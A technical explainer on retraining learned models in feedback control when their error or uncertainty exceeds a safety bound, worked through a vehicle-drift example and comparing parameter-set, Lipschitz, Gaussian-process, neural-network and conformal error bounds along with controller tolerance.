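# Retraining learned models when their error or uncertainty exceeds a safety bound

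## What the rule says and the parts it needs

A control system steers a physical process, such as a vehicle, a furnace or an insulin pump, by measuring the state of the process and computing an input that moves it toward a target. Many controllers choose that input using a model, a mathematical description that predicts how the process will respond. Engineers can derive part of the model from physics. The rest (friction, wind, wear, the behaviour of a person in the loop) is often too complicated for that, so they fit a function, called the learned model, to recorded data and add it to the physical equations. The model error is the difference between what the system does and what the learned model predicts.

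A learned model can go wrong after it enters service because the system meets inputs unlike those used to train and test the model (out-of-distribution inputs), or because the system itself changes, as a truck does when it takes on cargo. One rule for handling both cases is to run the system on the learned model only while the model's error stays within what the controller can withstand. When the error passes that limit or is about to, a cautious controller takes over until the model has been retrained and the new version has passed a test.

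An error bound is a number that the model error is claimed not to exceed, either with certainty or with a stated probability, under stated assumptions. The tolerance is the largest model error with which the controller still meets its safety requirement. The design is sound as long as the bound holds and lies below the tolerance. Designers often start from an uncertainty set, which is the collection of possible true systems or model errors that they commit to handling.

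### A vehicle with unknown drift

Take a vehicle at position x, in metres, on a straight track. Its velocity x' obeys

x' = u + f(x),

where u is the speed that the controller commands and f(x) is an unknown drift in metres per second, from slopes and wind, that varies from place to place. A learned model f̂(x) predicts the drift. The vehicle should follow a moving target, and the tracking error e is its distance from that target, positive when it is ahead and negative when it is behind. The controller commands the target's speed, subtracts the learned drift, and corrects the tracking error with gain k = 2 per second, so a vehicle one metre ahead slows by 2 m/s. Putting that command into the equation of motion cancels everything except

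e' = −k e + (f(x) − f̂(x)),

or e' = −k e + (model error). Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Feedback Linearization based on Gaussian Processes with event-triggered Online Learning*, arrive at the same form for more complicated systems, with a weighted sum of the position error and its derivatives in place of e, provided the designer knows how strongly the input acts.

With a perfect model, the tracking error decays toward zero, shrinking from 1 m to about 0.14 m in one second. With a constant model error of 0.4 m/s, the decay stops at 0.2 m, where the correction of 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 m/s balances the drift the model missed.

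The vehicle can measure its model error only at its current position. Suppose the controller commands 1.5 m/s, the learned drift is 0.3 m/s, and the vehicle moves at 2.2 m/s. The true drift is then 2.2 − 1.5 = 0.7 m/s, and the model error is 0.4 m/s. Dai, Lederer and colleagues (2026), in *Event-triggered Control and Online Learning for Networked Systems under Computational Delays*, describe this subtraction as the usual way to get training data, with the velocity estimated from successive position readings. Bounding the error ten metres further along the track requires an assumption about how fast the drift can vary.

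### One full cycle

In normal operation, the vehicle uses the learned drift to follow its target while a monitor tracks a quantity that reflects the model's quality. The trigger is the test that decides when retraining starts, and it fires when this quantity reaches a threshold. The error can keep growing while the computer reacts, so the threshold may have to lie below the tolerance. Once the trigger fires, a fallback controller that does not rely on the suspect model takes over. For instance, the vehicle might slow down and stay farther from obstacles.

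The vehicle then collects fresh data. It may need excitation, a deliberate disturbance of the input that makes the data reveal how the system responds. This is because a stationary vehicle yields no information about the drift elsewhere. Retraining means any change to the learned model from new data, from adding one data point to fitting the model afresh. If the new model passes its test, the vehicle resumes normal operation.

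Von Rohr, Solowjow and Trimpe (2022), in *Improving the Performance of Robust Control through Event-Triggered Learning*, give an algorithm for nearly the whole cycle, for linear systems that change rarely. It starts with a cautious controller that stabilises, with high probability, the systems in a wide uncertainty set. This controller runs with random excitation for a number of steps that the algorithm calculates beforehand. The algorithm uses the data to shrink the uncertainty set, then designs a better-performing controller for the smaller set and calculates a range in which its control cost should stay. When the observed cost leaves that range, the algorithm brings back the cautious controller, resets the model to its starting assumptions and begins learning again. It switches to the learned controller without a separate test, relying on the probabilistic guarantee built into the design.

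Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) include such a test in *Neural Simplex Architecture*. A neural network controls the system while a simple, verified controller stands by. If the network proposes an action after which the verified controller could no longer guarantee safety, the verified controller takes over and the network retrains in the background. In two of their case studies, an inverted pendulum and an artificial pancreas, the retrained network then runs in simulation for a set number of steps and regains control only if no new takeover would follow. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) also retrains the network after a takeover. Both papers retrain the controller in response to an unsafe proposed action, so they show the order of the steps but not how to monitor a model's error.

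Some methods need only part of the cycle. Umlauft and Hirche retrain by adding a single data point, and their controller keeps running on the updated model with no fallback in between.

### Three conditions that can fire the trigger

Nobody observes the model error everywhere, so a designer has to monitor something else instead. The three candidates can give conflicting results for the same model at the same moment.

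The rule can also trigger retraining when the model's own uncertainty estimate grows too large. A common choice of learned model in this literature is the Gaussian process, a regression method that returns a prediction and a standard deviation at every input. Umlauft and Hirche would ideally retrain just before the true model error stops the tracking error from shrinking. They cannot compute that moment because it depends on the unknown function, so they use a multiple of the standard deviation that bounds the model error with a stated probability. This allows retraining before any error appears, because the standard deviation rises as the vehicle approaches a stretch of track without data.

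A model can be accurate even where its uncertainty estimate is large. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this on CartPole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole. At every point of a grid of states, it applied the same 32 random actions to the environment and to each of five successive learned models. Inside the region that the method classed as sufficiently certain, every one-step prediction was off by less than 0.01. But the models were accurate over a considerably larger region, so a trigger based on certainty alone would have prompted retraining in places where the model was fine.

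A large error with small uncertainty is more dangerous than the reverse. When its hyperparameters are fixed, a Gaussian process's standard deviation depends on where the data lie, not on the values measured there. If the wind changes direction on a stretch of track that the vehicle has driven many times, the predictions become wrong but the standard deviation stays small.

In that case the measured error may be too large, which is a separate condition, and comparing predicted with actual velocity would reveal the change quickly. But this comparison detects an error only after it has occurred, covers only the places the vehicle visits, and mixes model error with noise. Solowjow and Trimpe (2019), in *Event-triggered Learning*, note that random disturbances will eventually push a running prediction's error past any fixed threshold, even when the model is perfect. They therefore use separate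 triggers for communication and retraining. A single crossing only makes the system transmit a fresh measurement, and retraining starts when the pattern of crossings over time no longer fits the model.

Finally, retraining can start when the system's performance leaves its expected range. In *Event-triggered Learning for Linear Quadratic Control*, Schlüter, Solowjow and Trimpe (2019) monitor the cost of a controller that minimises a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared inputs. They derive the range in which this cost should fall if the model is right, and retrain when the observed cost falls outside it. This ties learning to what the operator cares about, but it can miss a wrong model. In the simulation by von Rohr and colleagues, the last of the system's changes went undetected because the cost happened to stay in range. Solowjow and Trimpe constructed a starker case, in which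 the model understated how long disturbances persist and overstated how large they are. The two mistakes cancelled, so the average time between transmissions was almost exactly what the model predicted, although a correct model would have doubled it.

This happens in the vehicle because its feedback keeps the tracking error at 0.2 m despite a model error of 0.4 m/s, so an alarm set at 0.3 m does not fire. An operator who wants low running costs can accept this. It is worse for a safety argument, which may depend on a bound on the model error that has been exceeded without an alarm. A performance alarm can also fire when the model is perfect. If the motor cannot deliver the commanded speed, the tracking error grows regardless of what f̂ predicts.

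### How the rule differs from robust and adaptive control

A fixed robust controller would avoid retraining altogether. Its designer chooses an uncertainty set wide enough to cover everything that might happen and finds one controller that works across the whole set. For the vehicle, that could mean a higher gain, since with k = 20 per second a model error of 0.4 m/s leaves a tracking error of only 2 centimetres. Umlauft and Hirche note, however, that with high gain the input soon hits its limits and the controller amplifies noise. The wide uncertainty set also makes a robust controller perform worse, even in normal conditions. In a simulated three-state system, von Rohr and colleagues found that the total cost of their switching scheme was at most a third of the robust controller's. That saving depends on changes being rare, because every round of learning adds to the total cost.

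Continuous adaptive control constantly updates its parameters, so it can follow fast changes, but it needs inputs that keep varying. During quiet operation, the data may carry too little information and the estimates can diverge. This is a main reason Solowjow and Trimpe separate learning from normal operation. Schlüter and colleagues add the statistical concern that estimating a model while testing it can distort the test. Under the retraining rule, the model and controller stay fixed as long as the evidence supports them, so engineers can check the pair before using it.

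Retraining on a fixed schedule would be simpler than monitoring error or uncertainty, but Umlauft and Hirche object that nobody can choose a suitable interval without already knowing the function being learned, because some regions need more data than others.

### Where event-triggered learning came from

The idea of a trigger for retraining grew out of event-triggered control, in which the parts of a networked system save bandwidth by sending data only when something relevant happens (surveyed in *Machine Learning in Event-Triggered Control*, Sedghi, Ijaz and colleagues, 2020). Receivers can fill the gaps with model predictions, so a poor model leads to more messages. *Event-triggered Learning for Resource-efficient Networked Control* (Solowjow, Baumann and colleagues, 2018) proposes learning a new model only when the actual time between messages differs significantly from the time the current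 model implies. In a test on a real cart balancing a pole, the researchers added weights to the pole at 240 seconds, and messages became more frequent. After the mismatch had lasted 120 seconds, a learning experiment started, and with the new model the observed and expected times agreed very well. The two-minute wait is acceptable when the aim is to save communication, because it only adds some messages, but a vehicle leaving its lane cannot wait that long.

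### Five requirements

The rule must meet five requirements to work as a safety measure. Whether it can also govern AI systems such as language models depends on how many of these requirements can be met for those systems.

1. The error must be measurable. Someone has to be able to compare prediction with outcome, soon after the prediction and without too much noise. The vehicle needs one subtraction, but the published guarantees often assume cleaner data than real sensors give: both Umlauft and Hirche and Dai and colleagues take measurements of the state to be exact.

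2. The tolerance must follow from the safety requirement. If the vehicle has to stay within a certain distance of its target, the equation for e' converts that distance into a largest acceptable model error. Thresholds from statistics do a different job. The theory behind the trigger of Solowjow and colleagues limits false alarms, cases where the trigger fires although the model is still adequate, and it contains nothing about how much error would be dangerous.

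3. The warning must come before the harm, with enough time left for detection, computation and switching. Dai and colleagues cite about 40 and 200 milliseconds of computing time for two recent accelerated Gaussian process methods on a laptop, against a control period of 1 millisecond for some robots. Such a robot would act 40 to 200 times on the old model before the new one arrived.

4. The fallback must be safe from wherever it takes over. Phan and colleagues give the example of a rover whose fallback is to brake as hard as it can. That works only if the braking distance, v²/(2a) for speed v and deceleration a, is shorter than the distance to the nearest obstacle. At 2 m/s and 1 m/s² the rover needs 2 metres, and a trigger that fires 1.5 metres from a wall is too late. The fallback must also cope with whatever the system has turned into. Von Rohr and colleagues have to assume that one known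 controller stabilises nearly every system that could arise.

5. Retraining must reduce the error. The new data have to be informative, and they have to be still valid by the time the new model goes into use, which is why von Rohr and colleagues assume a known minimum time between changes. If the drift changes faster than the vehicle can learn it, every new model is out of date on arrival and the vehicle never gets out of fallback for long.

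## Bounding the error of a learned model

Measurements show the model error only in states the system has visited, so every method of bounding the error elsewhere combines data with an assumption. If the assumption is false, the method still returns a supposed bound, but the actual error may exceed it.

### Known physics and a learned remainder

Designers usually begin by making the learned part as small as they can. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write the model as

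f̂(x, u) = f̂ₙ(x, u) + f̂ₗ(x, u),

where x is the state, u is the input, f̂ₙ is a nominal model containing what engineers already know, and f̂ₗ is the remainder to be learned. The training data for the remainder are the differences between what the system did and what the nominal model predicted. If engineers know nothing about the system, they set the nominal model to zero and learn everything.

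For the vehicle, the nominal part is the commanded speed u and the remainder is the drift. An engineer with a survey of the track could move the effect of the slopes into the nominal part and leave only the wind to be learned. The remainder would then be smaller and probably smoother, which helps with most of the bounds.

Schoellig and colleagues explain that the resulting guarantee holds with certainty if the analysis treats the model error as a bounded disturbance, but only with some probability if it treats the error as a probability distribution.

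### Parameter sets narrowed by data

Sometimes engineers know the form of the remainder and lack only a few numbers in it. Each measurement then rules out some values of those numbers. Suppose that

y = θu + noise,

where the noise is never larger than 0.1 and the unknown θ lies between 0.5 and 1.5. An input of u = 1 gives y = 1.2. Since the noise can account for at most 0.1 of that, θ must lie in [1.1, 1.3]. A second measurement with u = 2 gives y = 2.5, which allows θ between 1.2 and 1.3, so only [1.2, 1.3] survives both. The larger input made the second measurement twice as precise. With u = 0.1 and y = 0.12, the allowed range would have been [0.2, 2.2], which rules out nothing new.

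*Adaptive Tube MPC* (Dey and Bhasin, 2026) applies the same step to linear systems x⁺ = Ax + Bu + d, where x⁺ is the next state and the disturbance d lies in a known set D. After each time step, the algorithm keeps only the pairs of matrices (A, B) in its current set for which x⁺ − Ax − Bu lies in D. The set never grows, and the algorithm never discards the true matrices because they pass this test every time.

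The surviving set [1.2, 1.3] gives a bound on the model error. If the model uses the midpoint θ̂ = 1.25, its prediction of θu is off by at most 0.05|u|. This holds even for untested inputs, such as u = 4, where the error is at most 0.2. The bound extends beyond the data because the engineer has assumed the form θu.

The bound is certain if the assumed form of the model is right, the starting range contains the true θ, θ stays constant, and the noise stays within its limit. If the noise exceeds its limit, the bound can be wrong in a way that is hard to detect. Suppose the true θ is 1.0 and the assumed noise limit is 0.1, but the noise sometimes reaches 0.2. A first measurement of y = 1.2 at u = 1 leaves the range [1.1, 1.3], which excludes the true value. If the second measurement at u = 1 is y = 1.0, it allows [0.9, 1.1], so the only value left is 1.1. This estimate looks exact but is wrong.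 If the second measurement were 0.95 instead, no value would be left, which would prove that some assumption is false and could trigger retraining.

Engineers can check the noise limit in part by recording the sensor under known conditions, although the recording may miss a rare larger disturbance. A generous limit is safe but makes the estimate less precise. If the assumed limit is 0.1 and the noise never exceeds 0.05, measurements at u = 1 cannot narrow the set below a width of 0.1. For linear systems, *Learning the Uncertainty Sets of Linear Control Systems via Set Membership* (2023) derives how fast the set shrinks with finite data, whereas earlier theory covered only what happens as the amount of data goes to infinity. *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Set Membership Estimation for Linear Systems* (Xu and Li, 2024) extends such rates from box-shaped disturbance limits to general convex ones.

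Two variants require the engineer to know less. *Beyond Bounded Noise* (Brändle, Chatzikiriakos and colleagues, 2026) allows noise with no upper limit, provided that large values are sufficiently rare. Its set contains the true parameters with high probability rather than certainty. *Output Feedback MPC with Adaptive Tubes* (Dey and Bhasin, 2026) covers systems whose sensors read only part of the state. The starting state is then also unknown, so the algorithm narrows a joint set of parameters and starting states.

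### A limit on how fast the error can change

The vehicle's drift has no known formula with a few missing numbers, so a parameter set is of little use. The engineer may still be able to say how abruptly the drift can vary along the track. Write Δ(x) = f(x) − f̂(x) for the model error at position x. A Lipschitz constant L is a number such that the errors at any two positions differ by at most L times the distance between them. It follows that

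|Δ(x)| ≤ |Δ(xᵢ)| + L · |x − xᵢ|

for any data point xᵢ. Suppose that the measured error at the nearest data point is at most 0.02 m/s and that the error changes by at most 0.2 m/s per metre. At a distance of 0.3 metres, it is at most 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.08 m/s. If the velocity reading itself is uncertain by 0.05 m/s, that amount comes on top and the bound becomes 0.13 m/s. With an exact reading, the bound reaches 0.4 m/s at 1.9 metres from the data. That is the model error which left the vehicle 0.2 metres off its target.

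*Planning with Learned Dynamics* (2020) extends the bound from one point to a whole region. It adds the largest training error to L times the largest distance from any point of the region to its nearest data point. With data every 0.6 metres along the track, every position between two data points is within 0.3 metres of one of them, so the bound of 0.08 m/s holds for the whole stretch. In the paper's example, the error of a straight line fitted to a curved function has L = 0.1919, and the bound over the interval from −1 to 2 is 0.1859.

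The error bound depends on whether the engineer limits the rate of change of the error itself or of the true function and the learned model separately. *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh, 2025) starts from a simple version in which the function and the model each change at a rate of at most L. The error can then change at a rate of up to 2L, because one may rise while the other falls. If the drift and its model can each vary by up to 0.5 m/s per metre, the bound at 0.3 metres is 0.02 + 2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.32 m/s, four times the earlier figure. The smaller constant of 0.2 is justified only if the learned model is known to follow the shape of the drift.

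The bound is certain to hold if L is a valid upper limit and the measurement noise is bounded. Engineers can sometimes get L from physics, for instance from the track's maximum design gradient. Otherwise they estimate it from data, typically from the steepest slope between pairs of measurements. No finite number of measurements can prove that L is large enough, because the steepest change may lie between the sampled points, although two measurements can be enough to prove it too small.

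Statistical results reduce this problem but do not remove it. *Lazily Adapted Constant Kinky Inference for Nonparametric Regression and Model-Reference Adaptive Control* (2017) updates its estimate as observations arrive and shows that the predictions become accurate, up to the observation error, as the data become dense. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) points out that earlier estimates had no guarantee of quality, and gives conditions under which its own estimate holds with high probability. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) uses a sampling result that, with (1/ε) ln(1/δ) samples, the fitted limit fails on less than a fraction ε of the sampling distribution, with probability above 1 − δ. Setting both ε and δ to 1 percent requires 461 samples. The remaining 1 percent of the distribution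 could still contain the gap between two buildings where the wind hits the vehicle, so a bound with an estimated constant is no longer certain. *Data-Driven Incremental GAS Certificate of Nonlinear Homogeneous Networks* (2025) also notes that its estimate converges only as the amount of data goes to infinity, and carries a confidence level when data are finite.

### The Gaussian process bound

A Gaussian process works with a softer description of smoothness. The designer chooses a kernel k(x, x′), a function that specifies how closely the drift at x should resemble the drift at x′. From measurements y of the drift, with noise variance σₙ², the method computes a prediction μ and a variance σ²:

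μ(x) = kₓᵀ (K + σₙ² I)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₓᵀ (K + σₙ² I)⁻¹ kₓ

Here K is the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of data points, kₓ is the vector of kernel values between x and each data point, and I is the identity matrix. The error bound has the form

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β σ(x) for all x in the region, with probability at least 1 − δ.

An example with a single noise-free measurement shows how much the bound depends on the kernel. The common squared exponential kernel, here 0.25 exp(−d²/(2ℓ²)), uses the distance d between two positions and a length scale ℓ that sets how quickly the correlation between the drift at those positions falls with distance. At 0.3 metres from the measurement, a length scale of 1 metre gives a standard deviation of 0.147 m/s and, with β = 2, a bound of 0.29 m/s. A length scale of 3 metres gives a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s and a bound of 0.10 m/s. If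 the drift varies over about 1 metre, the second bound is roughly a third of what it should be, and the mistake cannot be detected from a single measurement.

The standard deviation gives an error bound only under an assumption about the true function. The usual assumption is that the function belongs to the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space, roughly the set of functions that can be built from the kernel, and that its norm in that space is at most a known number B. The norm measures how strongly the function varies by the standard that the kernel sets. *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021) writes it as a sum of the function's squared components, each divided by its weight in the kernel, so components with little weight count heavily. Under this assumption, the true function lies within a confidence bound of β standard deviations around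 the prediction, which *Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty* (2021) applies to safety-critical control. With noise-free data, β can equal B, and noise makes it larger.

Hardly anyone can determine a value for B in practice. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) examines methods that tune a controller by trial while trying to avoid unsafe settings. It argues that nobody can currently derive B from ordinary engineering knowledge, and cites experiments in which too small a value led to significant safety violations. According to *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025), every known application of these methods replaces the calculation with a heuristic. The typical heuristic, according to the survey *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*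 (2025), is to multiply the standard deviation by a constant.

Ataei and colleagues give an example of how such a constant can fail. They fitted a Gaussian process to 1,000 samples of a cosine and used three standard deviations as the bound. The average bound was 0.02, but the root-mean-square error was about 0.045, and 36 percent of the test points fell outside the bound, compared with about 0.3 percent expected under a normal distribution. They attribute the failure to a variance that collapses as the samples get denser. A multiple of the standard deviation is therefore an error bound only when an argument justifies the choice of β.

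Researchers have tried to estimate the true function's RKHS norm from data. The fitted function's norm underestimates it, as *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) recounts. That paper proposes a deliberate overestimate and proves safety for the resulting algorithm. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) infers the norm from how quickly the approximation error falls as samples accumulate. It assumes that the designer can sample the function safely and without noise, which is realistic for a controller running on a computer but much less so for wind on a track.

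One response is to return to a Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* prefers it because engineers can interpret it and because, with bounded noise, it gives guarantees that hold with certainty. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* argues in effect that estimating the constant is about as hard as estimating the norm. Both points seem right if the advantage is mostly limited to systems whose physics supplies the constant, so that it doesn't have to be estimated from the same data as everything else.

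Another response is to assume that the true function is a random draw from the Gaussian process. *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* makes this assumption. This approach needs no bound on the function's norm, but it requires the kernel to describe the right distribution of functions and the noise to be Gaussian. The 2025 survey recommends non-Bayesian bounds, which treat the function as fixed but unknown, when safety has to hold robustly with a stated probability.

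A wrong kernel can invalidate all of these bounds. Schoellig and colleagues illustrate this with a car on wavy terrain that includes a stretch without measurements. A model with the correct periodic functions predicted the terrain well even across that stretch. A Gaussian process with suitably tuned settings appropriately gave a wider uncertainty band there, but with the wrong settings its predictions were biased and the band was too narrow. *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021) shows that, for the squared exponential kernel, the bound stays valid if the length scale is no longer than the true one, although the result does not limit how wide the bound becomes. For other kernel errors, the paper enlarges the noise variance and the standard deviation and adds an offset that grows with the measured values. This correction requires a limit on how wrong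 the kernel is, so the designer must still make an assumption about the kernel.

### Distance-aware bounds for neural networks

Neural networks handle large data sets better than Gaussian processes, whose fitting time grows with the cube of the number of samples, but an ordinary network gives no error bound with its predictions. Engineers can at least limit how fast the network's output changes with its input. For common activation functions, this rate is at most the product of the largest singular values of the layers' weight matrices, so that product is a valid Lipschitz constant. Spectral normalisation keeps the product below a chosen value by rescaling the matrices during training.

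Verification tools such as CROWN compute the range of outputs that a trained network can produce over a range of inputs. They don't constrain the true function that the network imitates. Ataei and colleagues emphasise that a bound on the model error also needs an assumption about this unknown function, and they assume a Lipschitz constant for it.

Their network, K-DAREK, has two blocks. The first consists of small normalised networks, one for each input, whose outputs add up to a set of features. The second turns the features into a prediction using splines, which are polynomial pieces joined at points called knots. The knots come from the training data, so the prediction error there is available. For a new input, the algorithm

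1. multiplies the distance to the nearest knot in each input by the Lipschitz constant of the first block and adds up the results,
2. bounds the error of the splines between the knots and adds the error observed at the knots,
3. multiplies the result of step 1 by the Lipschitz constant of the spline block and adds it to the result of step 2.

Splines help because a classical formula bounds their error between knots. For straight-line pieces between knots a and b, the error is at most (M/2) · |x − a| · |x − b|, where M is an upper bound on how fast the slope of the true function changes. If the slope of the vehicle's drift changes by at most 0.4 m/s per metre for each metre travelled, the error halfway between knots 0.6 metres apart is at most 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.018 m/s, plus any error at the knots. This bound is smaller than one based on steepness alone, but it requires knowing another constant,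 M.

On six public regression data sets with two input features each, no test value fell outside the bounds of the two-layer K-DAREK. Between 28 and 45 percent fell outside the three-standard-deviation bands of five-network ensembles, and less than 1 percent fell outside the bounds of a Gaussian process. K-DAREK's success comes partly from very wide bounds. In the cosine test that the Gaussian process failed, K-DAREK had no violations, but its average bound was 2.07. A cosine stays between −1 and 1, so a model that always predicts zero is never off by more than 1, and a bound of 2.07 is too wide to be useful to a controller.

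The guarantee is certain only if the Lipschitz constant of the true function is correct, but in practice Ataei and colleagues estimate it from the training data. They tested the effect of underestimating it on a cosine of amplitude 10 with 5 percent noise. With the full estimated constant, 1.5 percent of test points violated the bound, which they attribute to the noise. The share rose to 6.6 percent with half the constant and 44.5 percent with a tenth of it. The network's prediction error barely changed across the three cases, so testing accuracy alone would not reveal that the constant was too small.

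In *Data-Efficient System Identification via Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2024) also build the limit into the network. They estimate a bound on the error of a single prediction and another on the gap between simulated and true trajectories, which a controller that plans ahead needs. In simulations of three systems, their networks predicted better than ordinary ones, especially when data were scarce.

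### Conformal calibration

Conformal prediction needs neither a smoothness constant nor a particular type of model. The engineer sets aside N measurements that played no part in training, computes the size of the model error for each, and sorts the results. The bound is the j-th smallest error, where

j = ⌈(1 − α)(N + 1)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. *Conformal Contraction for Robust Nonlinear Control with Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) states the result and uses it where the designer cannot assume a known maximum for the model error. The next error is no larger than the bound with probability at least 1 − α.

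Suppose the vehicle has 99 calibration errors and the engineer accepts α = 0.1, so j = 90. If the new error is exchangeable with the old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and in 90 of them it is no larger than the 90th smallest old error. So if the 90th smallest error is 0.08 m/s, the next error is at most 0.08 m/s with a probability of at least 90 percent. For a probability of 99.9 percent, the engineer needs at least 999 calibration errors, and with exactly 999 the bound is the largest of them.

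"The same kind of quantity" means that the old and new errors are exchangeable: reordering them does not change their joint probability distribution. This assumption is weaker than independence, but a moving system easily violates it, as *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) acknowledges. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) gives three reasons: successive measurements along a trajectory depend on each other, the states the system visits change over time, and errors accumulate when a model predicts several steps ahead from its own predictions. Engineers can test old data for trends and dependence, but these tests cannot show whether future data will resemble the old data.

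A 90 percent bound for one prediction also gives little assurance about a whole trip, since 100 predictions would produce about ten misses on average. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) treats a complete run as one sample, which addresses both this problem and the dependence between successive errors. Each run's score is its largest state-estimation error, and the resulting bound covers all sampling times of a new run with probability 1 − α. The runs must be exchangeable, so they have to come from the same controller under the same conditions, and collecting 99 calibration errors requires 99 trips.

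Even then, the probability is an average over calibration sets and future runs, so it may not hold for each place or condition separately. If one trip in ten takes place in a storm, a 90 percent bound may fail on every stormy trip and still be correct, provided it holds on all the others.

A retrained model has new errors, so the old calibration no longer applies to it. The new bound may also lead to a different controller, which drives the system to different states. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows how updating the safety margins in this way can void the guarantee they were derived from, and corrects for the shift.

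There are three common ways to handle data that differ from the calibration set:

- Reweighting gives more influence to the calibration errors that resemble the new conditions. It needs the ratio between the new and old probability densities, and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes the difficulty of evaluating such quantities as the main obstacle to practical use, particularly with many variables.
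- Enlarging the bound protects against every new distribution within a chosen statistical distance of the old one. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes this option, in which the engineer has to choose the distance.
- Adaptive conformal inference widens the bound after misses and narrows it after successes. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) explains that this works even under distribution shift, but the guarantee concerns only the average error rate in the long run. The misses may cluster just after conditions have changed, when the vehicle most needs protection.

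### Choosing a bound

In their basic forms, all five methods assume that the system has not changed since the engineer collected the data. If the wind changes, for example, even the errors measured at the data points are out of date, however well the engineer chose the Lipschitz constant or kernel. Which method to use depends mainly on which assumption the engineer can justify for the system.

| Bound | Strength of the guarantee | Assumption that carries it | Can engineers check it? | Suitable when |
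|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter set | Certain with bounded noise, otherwise with a stated probability | Correct form of the model, constant parameters, valid noise limit | Partly: an empty set proves a mistake, but a set that is not empty proves nothing | Physics gives the equations and only a few numbers are missing |
| Lipschitz bound | Certain with a known constant and bounded noise; weaker if the constant is an estimate | Valid limit on how fast the error changes | Data can refute the constant but not confirm it; physics may supply it | There are few inputs and dense data |
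| Gaussian process, β times the standard deviation | Holds with a stated probability | Suitable kernel and known limit on the function's norm | Rarely: engineering knowledge does not yield the norm | Data are scarce and the function is smooth |
| Distance-aware neural network | Certain with known constants and bounded noise | Valid Lipschitz constants for the true function | As for the Lipschitz bound | There are too many data for a Gaussian process and wide bounds are acceptable |
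| Conformal calibration | Holds with a stated probability, on average over runs and conditions | Future errors exchangeable with past ones | Only for past data | The system repeats similar runs and the model is a black box |

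## Designing a controller that tolerates the bounded error

The engineer now has to compare the error bound with the controller's tolerance, because a learned model that is accurate enough for one controller can be too inaccurate for another.

### From a safety requirement to a tolerance

The vehicle's tracking error obeys e' = −k e + Δ, where Δ is the model error. If Δ never exceeds ε in either direction, solving this equation gives

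|e(t)| ≤ exp(−kt) · |e(0)| + (1 − exp(−kt)) · ε/k.

The first term decays to zero and the second approaches ε/k, so the tracking error settles within ε/k. If the vehicle must stay within 0.05 m of its target and k = 2 per second, the model error may be at most 2 × 0.05 = 0.10 m/s. The right-hand side is a weighted average of the starting error and ε/k, so a vehicle that starts within 0.05 m of its target stays within that distance.

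The tolerance also determines how much data the vehicle needs. Under the Lipschitz bound of 0.02 + 0.2 × distance, the model error can reach the tolerated 0.10 m/s at 0.4 metres from the nearest data point, so one measurement every 0.8 metres is enough. If the velocity reading is uncertain by 0.05 m/s, the permitted distance falls to 0.15 metres and the vehicle needs a measurement every 0.3 metres.

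The safety limit may change during operation. Dennstädt (2026), in *Model Predictive Control for output tracking with prescribed performance*, states the requirement as a "funnel", a limit ψ(t) on the tracking error that the designer can tighten in safety-critical phases and relax in others to save control effort. For the vehicle, the tolerance at each moment is kψ + ψ', where ψ' is the rate at which the limit changes. If the limit is narrowing by 0.05 m per second when it reaches 0.05 m, the tolerance is 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05 m/s, half its value under a constant limit. If it narrows by 0.15 m per second, the tolerance becomes negative before the limit reaches 0.05 m, and even a perfect model can't guarantee that the vehicle stays within the limit.

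### Errors that pass through the feedback loop

Unlike an error in the drift, an error in how strongly the input acts grows with the controller's command. This changes the tracking error and therefore the next command, creating a loop that can become unstable. The bound ε/k does not cover this case.

The standard analysis has three steps:

1. Separate the unknown part from the rest of the loop. It takes in the command v and returns an extra, unwanted input w, whose size is at most a fraction α of the command.
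2. Calculate the peak gain of the rest of the loop, which is the largest factor, over all frequencies, by which an oscillation in w comes back as an oscillation in v.
3. Multiply the peak gain by α. If both parts are stable on their own and the product is below 1, the whole loop is stable.

The third step is to check the small-gain condition. Suppose the peak gain is 1.25 and the relative input error is at most 0.6. Each trip around the loop multiplies a signal by at most 1.25 × 0.6 = 0.75. The sum 1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + … equals 4, so the loop amplifies a disturbance at most fourfold. With a relative error of 0.8, the product is 1 and the sum grows without limit. The loop therefore tolerates any relative input error below 1/1.25 = 0.8.

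The vehicle has exactly this peak gain if k = 2 and its motor has a time constant of 0.625 seconds, the time it takes to complete 63 percent of a change in speed. With k = 20 and the same motor, the peak gain rises to about 3.57 and the tolerated input error falls to 0.28. The higher gain makes the vehicle ten times less sensitive to a constant error in the drift, but it cuts the tolerance for input errors to about a third. The tolerance for error in a learned model therefore depends on where the error enters the loop.

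The slow motor also affects the first calculation. If the feedback correction lags by this time constant, the worst-case varying drift error can push the vehicle about 1.01ε metres from its target instead of 0.5ε, with ε in m/s. The 0.05 m limit then allows a model error of only about 0.05 m/s, compared with 0.10 m/s for a motor that responds instantly.

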